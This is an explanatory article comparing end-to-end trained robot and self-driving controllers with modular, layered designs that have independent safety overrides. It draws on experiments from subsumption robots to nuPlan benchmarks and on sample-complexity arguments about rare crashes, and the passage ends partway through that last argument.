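# End-to-end policies versus layered architectures with safety overrides in autonomous robots

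## Layered controllers, end-to-end policies and the designs between them

An autonomous robot's controller is software that turns readings from cameras, range finders and other sensors into movements, many times a second. Engineers can divide this work among separate parts, often with simple safety rules that take over in an emergency, or train one neural network to go directly from sensor readings to movements. Separate parts dominated self-driving research for more than two decades, as Nebot and Berrio Perez recount in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), but by 2024–25 the industry had begun a decisive move towards the single network. Builders of delivery robots, robot arms and humanoids face the same choice.

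A delivery robot is travelling along a pavement at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, when a child steps out from behind a parked van. In a layered controller, one layer follows the delivery route, while another reads only a range finder on the robot's front and brakes if anything is within a metre. The engineers have given the braking layer priority, so when the child comes within a metre, the brake command replaces the route-following command and the robot stops, whether or not the first layer identified a child. The same rule also stops the robot when a plastic bag drifts within range.

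If the robot instead uses a single trained network that turns camera images into wheel speeds, there is no braking rule to find. The robot slows for small figures at the edge of the pavement because human operators did so in the training recordings. It may well slow earlier than the layered robot, since it can respond to a pair of feet visible under the van before anything comes within range. Whether it would also slow for a child inside a cardboard box depends on what the network learned in training, and the engineers cannot determine that by reading its code.

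### The basic terms

Both robots follow a *policy*, the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. In current systems the policy is usually a trained network. The *task policy* pursues the robot's task, here getting a parcel to a door. The term excludes any safety mechanism layered over that policy.

A *modular architecture* splits the controller into modules that engineers build or train separately. In the usual chain for a car, as Nebot and Berrio Perez describe it, a perception module detects and classifies objects, a prediction module forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds, a planning module chooses a trajectory, and a control module converts it into steering, throttle and braking. The information that one module passes to the next is the *interface*. A common interface, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), reduces every moving object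 to a three-dimensional box. A child, for example, reaches the planner as a box with a position, a size and perhaps the label "pedestrian". Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, points out that the rest of the scene's context is usually lost at this step. A *layered architecture* instead runs several behaviours at once, with fixed rules for which one prevails.

*End-to-end training* means training the whole path from sensor input to action together. If perception is *f*, prediction is *g* and planning is *h*, the action for a sensor reading *s* is *h*(*g*(*f*(*s*))). Engineers who train the modules separately minimise three different errors: wrong boxes, wrong forecasts and bad plans. End-to-end training can use a single error, measured on the final action. The chain rule gives the contribution of every parameter in *h*, *g* and *f* to that error, so training can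 adjust them all at once. This is why Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, define an end-to-end system as a fully differentiable program from raw sensor data to a plan or a control command. They add that such a system need not be one opaque block, and several of the strongest designs in their survey keep recognisable perception and prediction parts that are optimised jointly.

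Training also needs a standard of good action. In *imitation learning* this is recorded expert behaviour. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, adjusts the policy's parameters *θ* to minimise the average of ℓ(π<sub>θ</sub>(*s*), *a*), where π<sub>θ</sub>(*s*) is the action the policy outputs in situation *s*, *a* is the action the expert took there, and ℓ measures the distance between them. *Reinforcement learning* replaces the expert with a numerical reward, such as points for progress and a penalty for collisions, and the policy improves by trial and error. Some of those trials will be unsafe, and Chen and colleagues found that almost all reinforcement learning work on driving had stayed in simulation. Developers now commonly use both methods in sequence. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe using imitation first, to produce a policy that drives like a competent human, and then reinforcement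 learning that concentrates on rare and dangerous situations.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it encounters in use. Snow or a move to a new city can cause it, and so can the policy's own mistakes, a case Chen and colleagues call covariate shift. Behaviour cloning treats each recorded moment as independent, but in use each action affects the next situation. Suppose the delivery robot drifts ten centimetres towards the kerb. Human operators never drove there, so the recordings contain no example of how to get back. The robot's next action is a little worse, and the errors compound.

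A *safety override* is any separate mechanism that can block or replace the task policy's action at run time. The *fallback* is what the robot does instead, which may be braking to a stop or following a complete second plan. Overrides use different tests to decide when to intervene, ranging from a fixed distance to a forecast of where everything will be. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes rules that developers integrate into a driving model from rules that an external safety system applies. A planner that deducts points for passing close to pedestrians has a safety rule but no override, because nothing outside the planner can reject its choice.

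### Brooks's subsumption architecture

The best-known layered design comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gat recalled in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) that the dominant view in AI in the mid-1980s was that a mobile robot's controller should consist of a sensing system, a planning system and an execution system. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), Brooks made two practical objections to such chains: the robot cannot run until every piece has been built, and any later change to one piece must either leave its interfaces untouched or spread to its neighbours.

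Brooks divided the problem by behaviour. He listed eight levels of competence, from avoiding contact with objects (level 0) to reasoning about how objects behave (level 7), and proposed to build them one at a time, adding each to the working levels below it. He called the result a *subsumption architecture*. By 1986 he had finished levels 0 and 1 and started on level 2.

Each layer consists of simple processors that send messages to one another along fixed "wires". In level 0, *avoid*, one processor turns the readings of twelve sonars into a map of nearby obstacles. Another treats each obstacle as the source of a repulsive force and adds up the forces, and a third turns the robot away when the total becomes significant. A fourth, Collide, sends a halt signal if something lies directly ahead. Level 1, *wander*, picks a new heading about every ten seconds and adjusts it to avoid obstacles,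 using the total force computed in level 0. Level 2, *explore*, looks for a corridor of free space and steers the robot along it, replacing the random headings with its own. Brooks planned to find corridors with stereo cameras, but that part was unfinished, so the robot used sonar instead.

The layers interact mainly through *suppression*. A wire from a higher layer ends at the input of a processor in a lower one, and a message on that wire replaces the usual input for a set time. When level 1 issues a heading, for instance, the heading replaces the escape command that level 0 is sending to the motors. The lower layer keeps computing, and if the higher layer sends no new message before the time runs out, the lower layer's command gets through again.

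Priority in Brooks's design therefore runs from the top down: exploring suppresses wandering, and wandering suppresses running away. Popular accounts often reverse this and have the primitive reflex overrule the more sophisticated layer above it, which is how a safety override works and how the delivery robot's brake worked in the opening example. Under Brooks's rule, the route-following layer could have overruled the avoiding layer, and the child's safety would have depended on the route-following layer steering around obstacles by itself. Brooks built his level 1 to steer around obstacles in this way. His robot was robust mainly because its lower layers never stopped running, and much less because they could overrule the higher ones.

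The one exception in the wiring is the halt signal from Collide, which works like a modern override. No higher layer suppresses it, so an obstacle directly ahead stops forward motion regardless of which layer is in control.

Brooks ran the controller in simulation and on a physical robot about 17 inches across, which spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room. When people walked in front of it while it explored, it detoured and still reached its original goal. With only level 0 running, two people could herd it through doorways. It hit nothing in several hours of operation, though Brooks noted that the moving obstacles had been kept slow and that a fast one might well cause a collision. These trials are good evidence that engineers can add behaviours to a working robot without rewriting it, but they provide little evidence about safety around people.

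The end-to-end counterpart from the same years is ALVINN, which Pomerleau (1988) described as a three-layer network that took images from a camera and a laser range finder and output a steering direction. He reported that, after training on simulated road images, it followed real roads under certain conditions. Kapse reports that its hidden layer had 29 units. In a follow-up, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained ALVINN in under five minutes by having it copy a human driver, an early case of imitation learning.

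### Two choices, four designs

These designs differ in two separate ways: whether developers build the task policy in modules or by joint training, and whether a separate override stands between the task policy and the motors. A single scale from hand-built layers to a trained network would conflate the two.

| | No separate override | Separate override |
|---|---|---|
| **Task policy built in modules** | Detector, predictor and planner in a chain; the planner's command goes straight to the wheels | The same chain, with a range sensor wired to the brakes |
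| **Task policy trained jointly** | One network from camera images to wheel speeds | One network proposes a path; a checker accepts it or substitutes a fallback |

A floor-scrubbing robot in a supermarket illustrates the top row. A detector draws boxes around shoppers, a predictor extends their paths, and a planner looks for a route that covers the floor while keeping away from people. Without an override, all the safety rules are inside this chain. If the detector misses a shopper, the planner has no box to steer around, and no later stage can correct the error. A laser scanner at ankle height, with its own circuit to the brakes, adds an override. Because the scanner does not depend on the detector, the robot stops for the missed shopper. Brooks's robot also belongs in the top-row cell with an override, because it has a halt line.

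In the bottom row, a single network drives the scrubber. Its developers can do a great deal for safety before deployment by training it on recordings of careful operators, penalising near misses in the reward and simulating rare dangers. Without an override, though, nothing checks the network's output before it reaches the wheels. With an override, the network only proposes a path, and a checker tests that path before the robot moves.

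Janssen and colleagues built a driving system of this last kind. They took a published end-to-end network, TransFuser++, without retraining it, and added a checker that scores each proposed path for risk. When the checker rejects a path, a conventional planner computes another. In simulated encounters with vehicles that run a red light, some of them emergency vehicles, the combined system had 89 per cent fewer collisions than the network alone. The test favoured the checker in two ways. The simulator supplied exact speeds and lane positions and identified the emergency vehicles, all of which a real car would have to sense for itself. Janssen and colleagues had also written right-of-way rules for this situation, so the result gives little indication of how the checker would cope with a danger its designers had not foreseen.

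Some real designs don't fit neatly into one cell, because joint training and the independence of a checker are both matters of degree. Chen and colleagues describe systems whose developers first train the perception layers on labelled images, freeze them, and then train only a small decision-making part by reinforcement learning. The checker in the red-light experiment got its estimates of other vehicles' positions from the network it was checking, and a checker that relies on such estimates can miss whatever the network misses.

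### Two meanings of "end to end"

Much of the public argument over these designs is confused because "end to end" can refer to either a system's training or its architecture. Chen and colleagues use it for joint training. So does Dragomir Anguelov of the robotaxi company Waymo. Understanding AI's article *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes him as calling the phrase a description of a training strategy rather than an architecture. In this sense, an end-to-end system can have both modules and an override.

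Others use the phrase, usually with "pure" in front, for a system with no independent check. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns against "pure end-to-end" networks and contrasts them with the company's own system, which has an independent validation layer. An executive told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar. Yet eight months earlier, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) had described a model that "supports full end-to-end signal backpropagation during training", with a separate layer to verify its trajectories. That design is end-to-end in how it is trained, but it is not "pure end-to-end" because a separate layer checks its output. The trucking developer PlusAI (2026) also discusses its model under the end-to-end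 label, even though an independent safety layer filters out unsafe plans. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, uses the term in a third way in a post that presents end-to-end design as the removal of hand-written "glue code".

Whether to train the network jointly and whether to add an override are separate choices, and an argument about one does not settle the other. If a trial found that a jointly trained network crashed less often than a chain of modules, with no override on either, that would be a reason to prefer the bottom row of the grid. It would not show whether a brake over the better network would have prevented some of the remaining crashes. The red-light experiment compared one network with and without an override, so it offers no evidence on whether a modular driver would have done better or worse. Comparisons along the diagonal, such as a modular car with an override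 against a jointly trained car without one, are the hardest to interpret, because a gap in crash rates could come from either difference.

In practice, the choices affect each other. When the task policy seldom errs, an override has fewer errors to prevent and more chances to interrupt unnecessarily. The form of the network's output also affects how far ahead a checker can look. If the network outputs only the next wheel speed, the checker can judge only a single instant. TransFuser++ outputs ten path points a metre apart, so a checker can examine ten metres of intended travel before the car starts to cover it.

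## What joint training gains over separately built modules

Advocates of joint training expect it to correct two faults they see in modular controllers. The interface between modules can discard information the decision needs, and training each module on its own target does not penalise errors in proportion to the harm they cause. If joint training corrects both, a jointly trained task policy should drive better than a modular one, whether or not either has a safety override.

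### Lost information and misdirected training

The example of the delivery robot and the parked van shows how an interface loses information. If the robot's detector draws boxes only around vehicles and whole pedestrians, a van with nobody behind it and a van with a child's feet visible underneath produce the same single box, and the planner must output the same speed for both. A better planner would not help, because if perception *f* gives the same boxes for two sensor readings, so that *f*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*(*s*<sub>2</sub>), then *h*(*g*(*f*(*s*<sub>1</sub>))) = *h*(*g*(*f*(*s*<sub>2</sub>))) for any prediction module *g* and planner *h*. When the two situations require different actions, the robot gets at least one of them wrong. Engineers can add an entry for feet under vehicles, but only if they think of that case.

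The complaint about training targets is that they ignore how much the robot's behaviour depends on each error in the information a module passes on. If the detector misplaces an object by a small displacement *e*, a typical target penalises it by |*e*|², whatever the object is. The resulting change in *C*, the error in the robot's final action, is roughly ∇*C* · *e*, where ∇*C* measures how quickly *C* changes as the object's reported position moves. For a bicycle locked to a railing across the road, ∇*C* is close to zero, while for a child at the kerb it may be large. Separate training penalises a 30-centimetre mistake equally in both cases, so it will favour a detector that locates several bicycles more accurately even if it locates the child less accurately. In joint training, the correction that reaches the detector is proportional to ∇*C*, so the detector improves most where its errors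 change the action most.

This reasoning assumes that training will find the better solution and that the final error is a good measure of driving. Each assumption has failed in some experiments.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, explained why the company abandoned explicit modules in an October talk at a computer-vision conference, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025). Tesla had first used them because they were easier to debug. But he said the interface between perception and planning is "very ill-defined" and can lose critical information, including how uncertain the perception system is. He also said engineers struggle to write down what people want from a driver. For example, braking too early for an obstacle makes a car slow, braking too late makes it uncomfortable, and the right moment varies with speed and situation. In a post on X, quoted at length in the blog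 essay *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, he added that the gradients in an end-to-end network flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs".

In one of his examples, a Tesla on a two-way road steers into the oncoming lane to get around a large puddle in its own lane. A planner with hand-written penalties would normally avoid the oncoming lane. Its engineers would have to choose a penalty for driving through standing water and weigh it against the risk of crossing the line, which depends on how much clear road is visible ahead.

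Losing information between perception and planning is a separate problem from the difficulty of coding human values. A planner that reads only a list of vehicles and pedestrians cannot steer around a puddle, because the list has no entry for one. But developers could learn how undesirable it is to drive through a puddle from human driving, without changing the perception module. The difficulty of coding human values is therefore a good reason to learn the planner from data, but not by itself a reason to train it jointly with perception.

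### A robot arm trained three ways

The most direct test of the argument is *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2015), which examined whether training perception and control jointly gives better performance than training each separately. The experiments used a PR2, a two-armed research robot, and four tasks: hanging a coat hanger on a rack, pushing a block through the matching hole of a shape-sorting cube, hooking a toy hammer's claw beneath a nail, and screwing a cap on a bottle. The network turned camera images and joint readings into motor torques.

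All three versions began with vision layers that the team had trained to predict the target object's position. In the version closest to a standard modular design, the vision layers passed this prediction to the control layers. In another, the team removed the last vision layer and passed on the learned features beneath it, which were a set of image points. In the end-to-end version, the team then trained the vision and control layers together.

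| Success at the training positions | Predicted position passed on | Learned features passed on | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | 55.6% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Shape-sorting cube | 0% | 70.4% | 96.3% |
| Toy hammer | 8.9% | 62.2% | 91.1% |
| Bottle cap | not reported | 55.6% | 88.9% |

Each figure comes from 18 to 45 trials. The predicted positions were accurate to about a centimetre, but several tasks allowed an error of only a few millimetres. Joint training also shifted the vision layers' points from the background towards the target object and the robot's arm, as one would expect if training now rewarded accuracy where the task required it.

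The middle column suggests that much of this gain does not need joint training. Passing features instead of a position widens the interface without changing the vision layers. On the three tasks with complete figures, this closed 65 to 75 per cent of the gap between the modular version and the joint one. Joint training closed the rest, adding 11 percentage points on the coat hanger and 33 on the bottle cap. Developers who pass learned embeddings (lists of numbers that a network computes to represent its input) between modules might therefore get most of the benefit on some tasks, but their robot would still fail at the bottle cap nearly half the time.

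Few later experiments on robot arms separate these effects as clearly. The newsletter article *Same Building Blocks, Different Machines* observes that most robot systems with explicit modules still train them separately, and that robotics has no strong counterpart to the jointly trained modular designs common in driving research. *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (Dalal, 2025) also provides newer evidence for keeping some hand-built structure. A policy that chose among ready-made movements, such as lifting, learned 43 of 50 simulated manipulation tasks in three days of training, while a policy that output raw actions learned 21. Both policies were trained with rewards from the task, but the one with ready-made movements did not have to learn low-level control by trial and error.

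### Problems that decompose well

Levine and colleagues first trained the vision layers to locate objects and, separately, trained the robot's movements to a basic level of competence. They then joined the two and trained the network as a whole. They did this in stages to save time on the robot, but theoretical work has since given a more general reason for the practice.

When a detector and a planner both start with random parameters, the planner's output is close to noise, so the error in the final action carries little information about whether the detector found the child. The planner cannot learn much either, because its input is equally meaningless. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, analysed this problem mathematically and in experiments, and found that gradients in end-to-end training can be much noisier and less informative than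 those in a decomposed approach. As a result, end-to-end training was slower, and it stopped making progress as the problem grew.

*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) asks whether end-to-end training will keep working as networks grow more complex, and argues that it makes poor use of their modular structure. In the worst cases in simple experiments, this inefficiency stopped learning altogether.

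These failures are evidence against training a whole system from scratch using only the error in its final output, but few developers of large robots do that. Elluswamy said that Tesla's network can also learn to predict objects, road boundaries and traffic lights as auxiliary tasks, which can help it choose the right control actions. Successful joint training thus often uses the same intermediate targets that a modular team would use, but the targets guide the network's internal features without limiting what the planner receives.

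Rodney Brooks, who built the subsumption robots of the 1980s, raises a broader objection in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, arguing that the successes people cite for end-to-end learning relied on carefully engineered processing of the input. Enthusiasts expect learning from data to displace hand-built methods in robotics as it did in speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Elluswamy's post appeals to this history when it places Tesla "on the correct side of scaling". Speech systems typically cut the signal into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each into frequency bands, using methods that engineers had developed to keep speech intelligible over telephone lines. Image networks use convolution, which makes them recognise a cat in the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Language models receive text already divided into common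 word fragments.

The robot-arm experiment supports his view. Levine and colleagues gave their network a fixed, hand-designed layer that converts image features into coordinates. In a test of how accurately the vision layers could locate an object, the average error was 1.30 centimetres with this layer and 4.75 centimetres with a conventional arrangement.

Brooks argues that dexterous robots will need engineered touch sensing before they can learn effectively. A human hand has about 17,000 low-threshold touch receptors, and he describes an experiment in which a woman with anaesthetised fingertips took four times as long to pick up and light a match. Companies that train humanoids on video of human hands record no touch data. Joint training cannot fix this, because the information is missing at the sensor rather than lost between modules. The objection is weaker for driving, where cameras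 and range finders already record most of what a driver needs.

### Removing the planned trajectory

The interface between planning and control can also hurt performance. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, using racing drones that must fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. The usual approach, optimal control, first computes the fastest possible trajectory and then uses a controller to follow it. The trajectory serves as the interface by specifying where the drone should be at every moment, and the controller is designed only to keep the drone close to it.

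Song and colleagues compared this with a reinforcement-learning policy that had no trajectory to follow. The main part of the reward was the distance the drone gained towards the next gate at each step, |*g* − *p*<sub>*k*−1</sub>| − |*g* − *p<sub>k</sub>*|, where *g* is the centre of the gate and *p<sub>k</sub>* is the drone's position at step *k*. The reward also included a small penalty for fast rotation and a larger one for crashes.

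In a simulator with simple physics, the trajectory follower was the fastest, at 4.92 seconds a lap, but it completed only 44 per cent of its flights. The learned policy took 5.14 seconds and completed every flight. With more realistic physics, the trajectory follower never finished, and on a real drone it crashed immediately after launch. The learned policy completed 85 per cent of its real flights, averaging 5.35 seconds a lap. A more flexible optimal controller, which follows a path without a fixed timetable, completed half its real flights at 5.54 seconds. Earlier researchers had flown the trajectory follower reliably at 6.12 seconds a lap by planning for less thrust than the drone could deliver.

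Two further tests isolated the cause. Song and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning policy to follow the same planned trajectory as the optimal controller. It followed the trajectory less accurately, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimiser. They then used reinforcement learning to train one policy to follow the trajectory and another to make progress towards the gates. Under realistic physics, the first policy failed while the second passed every gate. The advantage came from removing the interface between planning and control. When a real drone falls behind schedule, perhaps because the battery voltage has dropped, a controller that must catch up with the plan can cut a corner and hit a gate. The gate-seeking policy has no schedule to catch up with, so it continues towards the gates from its current position.

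This is strong evidence that a fixed interface can rule out good behaviour, but only for planning and control. The experiment did not test joint training with perception, because every controller received near-perfect data on the drone's position from a motion-capture system.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde et al., 2025) made the comparison fairer to classical methods. It examined earlier studies in which reinforcement learning had beaten classical controllers at following trajectories with a quadrotor. Researchers had often optimised the learned controller for the exact task but left the classical one hand-tuned for hovering. Some had also given only the learned controller information about the path ahead. Kunapuli and colleagues removed these differences, using the same objective to train the learned policy and to tune the classical controller's eight parameters automatically.

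The two controllers then performed about equally in most tests, though the learned one recovered faster from a disturbance while the classical one settled closer to the target. Both had to follow a given trajectory, so the result agrees with what Song and colleagues found when they kept the trajectory in place. It also suggests some caution about the race, because part of the more flexible optimal controller's deficit may reflect its reliance on manual tuning by an expert.

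### A hand-built planner in unfamiliar places

A 2021 experiment with ground robots points the other way. *Machine Learning Methods for Local Motion Planning*, by Xu, Xiao and colleagues, compared two ways of steering a small wheeled robot through a field of obstacles. The end-to-end policy converted range-finder readings directly into speeds. The alternative kept a classical planner, which samples possible movements and picks the best by a fixed formula, and used a learned policy only to adjust the planner's settings, such as its maximum speed, once a second.

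Xu and colleagues trained both the end-to-end policy and the adjusted planner in simulation on 10, 50 or 250 obstacle courses and tested them on 50 others. After training on ten courses, the end-to-end policy was the fastest on those ten but failed badly on the unfamiliar ones. Training on 250 courses reduced the problem but did not remove it. They then ran a real robot three times on each of three new courses. The end-to-end policy finished all three runs on the easy course, one on the medium course and none on the hard one. The adjusted planner finished every run. Its better version, which used a map built from recent sensor readings, took 19.0 seconds on the hard course, while the same planner with its standard settings took 53.7 seconds.

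Nine runs per method is a small sample. Both policies earned rewards for moving forward and reaching the finish line, the kind of task-level objective that advocates of joint training recommend, but only one had a hand-built planner between the network and the wheels. That planner has its own collision avoidance, so the network could choose poor settings without steering the robot into a wall. The comparison therefore partly measures the value of a safety check inside the task policy, as well as how well modules generalise.

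### Replayed drives and simulated ones

In driving research, the measured benefit of joint training has depended heavily on the type of test. An *open-loop* test replays a recorded drive and measures how far the planner's intended path at each moment is from the path the human drove. In a *closed-loop* test, the planner controls a simulated or real car, so each action changes what it senses next. Only a closed-loop test can reveal compounding errors, because an open-loop test continues from the human's path at every step, whatever the planner chose.

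In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) ran both kinds of test on nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a collision that is the planner's fault usually reduces the scenario's score to zero.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, with traffic that reacts |
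|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |

The ranking nearly reverses between the two score columns. PDM-Open, the best open-loop planner, is a small network whose only inputs are the centre line of its route and the car's own recent motion, so it has no information about other vehicles.

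The Intelligent Driver Model, which is more than twenty years old, sets a car's acceleration by one formula, *a*(1 − (*v*/*v*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>δ</sup> − (*s*\*/*s*)²). Here *v* is the current speed, *v*<sub>0</sub> the target speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and *s*\* a safety margin. Engineers choose the maximum acceleration *a* and the exponent δ by hand. The car accelerates until it nears its target speed or the gap shrinks towards the margin. PDM-Closed runs this formula at five target speeds and three positions across the lane to produce fifteen candidate paths. It simulates each candidate for four seconds, with other vehicles keeping their present speed and direction, and picks the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. If even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard.

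This experiment did not test joint training, although people often cite its result against end-to-end driving. The simulator gave every planner a detailed map and the exact position of every object, so there was no perception to train. PDM-Closed also chose its paths with a scoring function that closely resembled the benchmark's own. The experiment did show that an imitation-trained planner can match human recordings closely and still drive badly, which undermines the assumption that the final error used in training is a good measure of driving.

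Learned planners have since caught up with PDM-Closed on the same benchmark. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) lists a score of 90.6 for CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, against 92.1 for PDM-Closed. A learned planner whose output is refined by rules leads the list at 92.9. PDM-Closed has done poorly on harder tests. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) points out that it cannot change lanes, and *nuPlan-R* (2025) found that rule-based planners lose points when the surrounding traffic behaves more realistically. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) reports a score of 42.5 for PDM-Closed on interPlan, a version of nuPlan with more unusual situations.

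In the same work, replacing PDM-Closed's crude forecasts with perfect knowledge of where every vehicle would go raised its score on the standard benchmark only from 92.8 to 93.8. With no forecasts at all, the score fell to 41.1. The planner needed some forecast but gained almost nothing from a better one, so a team could spend a long time making a prediction module more accurate without improving the driving. This supports the complaint about training targets, that a module's own error is a poor guide to the harm it causes. It also limits what joint training could have gained from prediction in these scenarios, since even perfect forecasts added only one point.

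Open-loop scores remain common despite their weaknesses. Elluswamy warned in his talk that a model trained on large amounts of human driving may show "amazing" open-loop performance that does not carry over to the road. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) notes that a policy can do well on open-loop tests by extrapolating the car's own motion. *Same Building Blocks, Different Machines* describes an extreme case in which researchers blanked out all the camera images of an end-to-end network called VAD, and its open-loop planning score barely changed. Most of the recordings showed a car going straight at a steady speed, so continuing as before was usually the right answer. The best systems also score close to human drivers on NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, but according to *Lao Siji* (2026), those scores only weakly reflect closed-loop ability.

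### Sixteen textbook planners on one network's perception

A closed-loop experiment by Look comes closer to testing the original argument, because the planners had to work with imperfect, learned perception. Look froze UniAD, a well-known network whose developers trained perception, prediction and planning together, and replaced only its planner with each of sixteen textbook designs in turn. Each design combined a method for choosing a path with one for choosing speeds along it. The tests ran in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings and renders new camera images as the car moves. Its 436 scenarios include cars that stand in the road, come towards the test car or steer into it.

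UniAD's planner scored 32.0 out of 100, and the best replacement scored 41.8. The replacement first searched for a drivable path around stationary obstacles, then optimised the car's movement over the next three seconds, checking it against the forecast position of every other vehicle. Much of the gain came from avoiding stationary cars, which UniAD's planner hit in 31 of 80 scenarios and the replacement hit in 13. The replacement did no better against cars that steered at the test car.

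Picking the best of sixteen planners after seeing the results overstates how well the textbook approach performs. Nine of the planners beat UniAD's and seven did worse, and their average was about 33.5, barely above UniAD's score. However, Look had not tuned any of them on HUGSIM, and two gained at least nine points, so the best results are probably not due to luck. UniAD is also an older end-to-end design, and WA-JEPA, a newer learned model, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios.

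UniAD's planner reads the perception system's internal features, which hold more information than a list of objects. The textbook planners received only explicit outputs: tracked objects, their forecast paths, a prediction of the space vehicles would occupy, and a map of the drivable area. If lost information had been the main limit on UniAD's driving, its own planner should have outperformed the replacements. In 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car, the best replacement completed the route using the same perception, so in those runs the explicit outputs contained the necessary information and UniAD's planner had failed to use it.

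Other work on driving also suggests that a wider interface is not always better. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that compressing the perception features before they reach the planner made closed-loop driving substantially more robust. *Same Building Blocks, Different Machines* reports that in the PARA-Drive study, planning became more robust when researchers removed most of the connections between the modules of a jointly trained network. A plausible reason is that a planner trained by imitation can come to rely on any detail that happens to accompany the expert's actions, and a narrower interface passes on fewer such details. A detail like the feet under the van would still be worth keeping, but a planner trained on recordings may not learn to pick it out.

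The textbook planners in Look's experiment may have benefited from joint training, because the UniAD perception they used had been trained partly on the errors of UniAD's own planner. The experiment did not measure this benefit. To measure it, an experimenter would have to train the same perception network twice, with and without the planner's error, and then test both versions in closed loop with the same planner.

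## Why rare failures favour separate parts

In Look's simulated tests, collisions were so common that a few hundred runs were enough to compare planners. On real roads, serious failures are much rarer. The United States had 1.10 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). A developer who wants a robot car to match human drivers must show that it fails about as rarely as they do.

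Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argued in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* that the rarity of failures is a reason to build a controller from separate parts. Both lead Mobileye, which competes with Tesla. Their argument concerns *sample complexity*, the number of examples engineers need to train a system or check that it is good enough.

### The miles needed to demonstrate a crash rate

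Suppose testers want to know whether a system fails in a fraction ε of examples or in 2ε. If the true rate is 2ε, the first failure appears on average after 1/(2ε) examples. Testers who examine far fewer will probably see no failure in either case, so they cannot tell the two rates apart. Checking the complete system therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training it to take several orders of magnitude more.

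*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same reasoning to miles driven. If a car fails with probability *F* in each mile, it completes *n* miles without failure with probability (1 − *F*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below *F*, testers need this probability to fall to 0.05, which takes *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *F*), or roughly 3/*F*, failure-free miles.

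| Event | Human drivers' rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. These are minimum figures because they assume a perfect record. The same cars would need 8.8 billion miles to estimate a fatality rate like that of human drivers to within 20 per cent, which would take about 400 years. Strictly, each software update restarts the count, as *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out.

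Evidence gathered before road testing can reduce the number of test miles required. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) used Bayesian methods that take such evidence into account, and in one case the requirement was 69 million miles instead of 275 million. For stricter claims about fatalities, though, the mileage was prohibitive under every method the paper compared.

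### Multiplying small probabilities

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua avoid the 1/ε requirement by using knowledge of how failures happen. Their example is a two-step collision-avoidance module. A detector finds vehicles anywhere in the image, and a second step responds only to those in a dangerous position, such as directly ahead. The module fails when a vehicle is in a dangerous position (event *z*<sub>2</sub>) and the detector misses it (event *z*<sub>1</sub>), which has probability P[*z*<sub>2</sub>] · P[*z*<sub>1</sub> | *z*<sub>2</sub>].

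They then assume that the detector misses dangerous vehicles no more often than vehicles in general. Dangerous vehicles are close, and an unusual vehicle, such as a farm machine, is more likely to be at the roadside than directly ahead. The failure probability is then at most P[*z*<sub>1</sub>] · P[*z*<sub>2</sub>]. If the detector misses a vehicle in one example in 10,000, and one example in 1,000 contains a vehicle in a dangerous position, the module fails at most once in ten million examples. Testers can confirm each rate with tens of thousands of examples.

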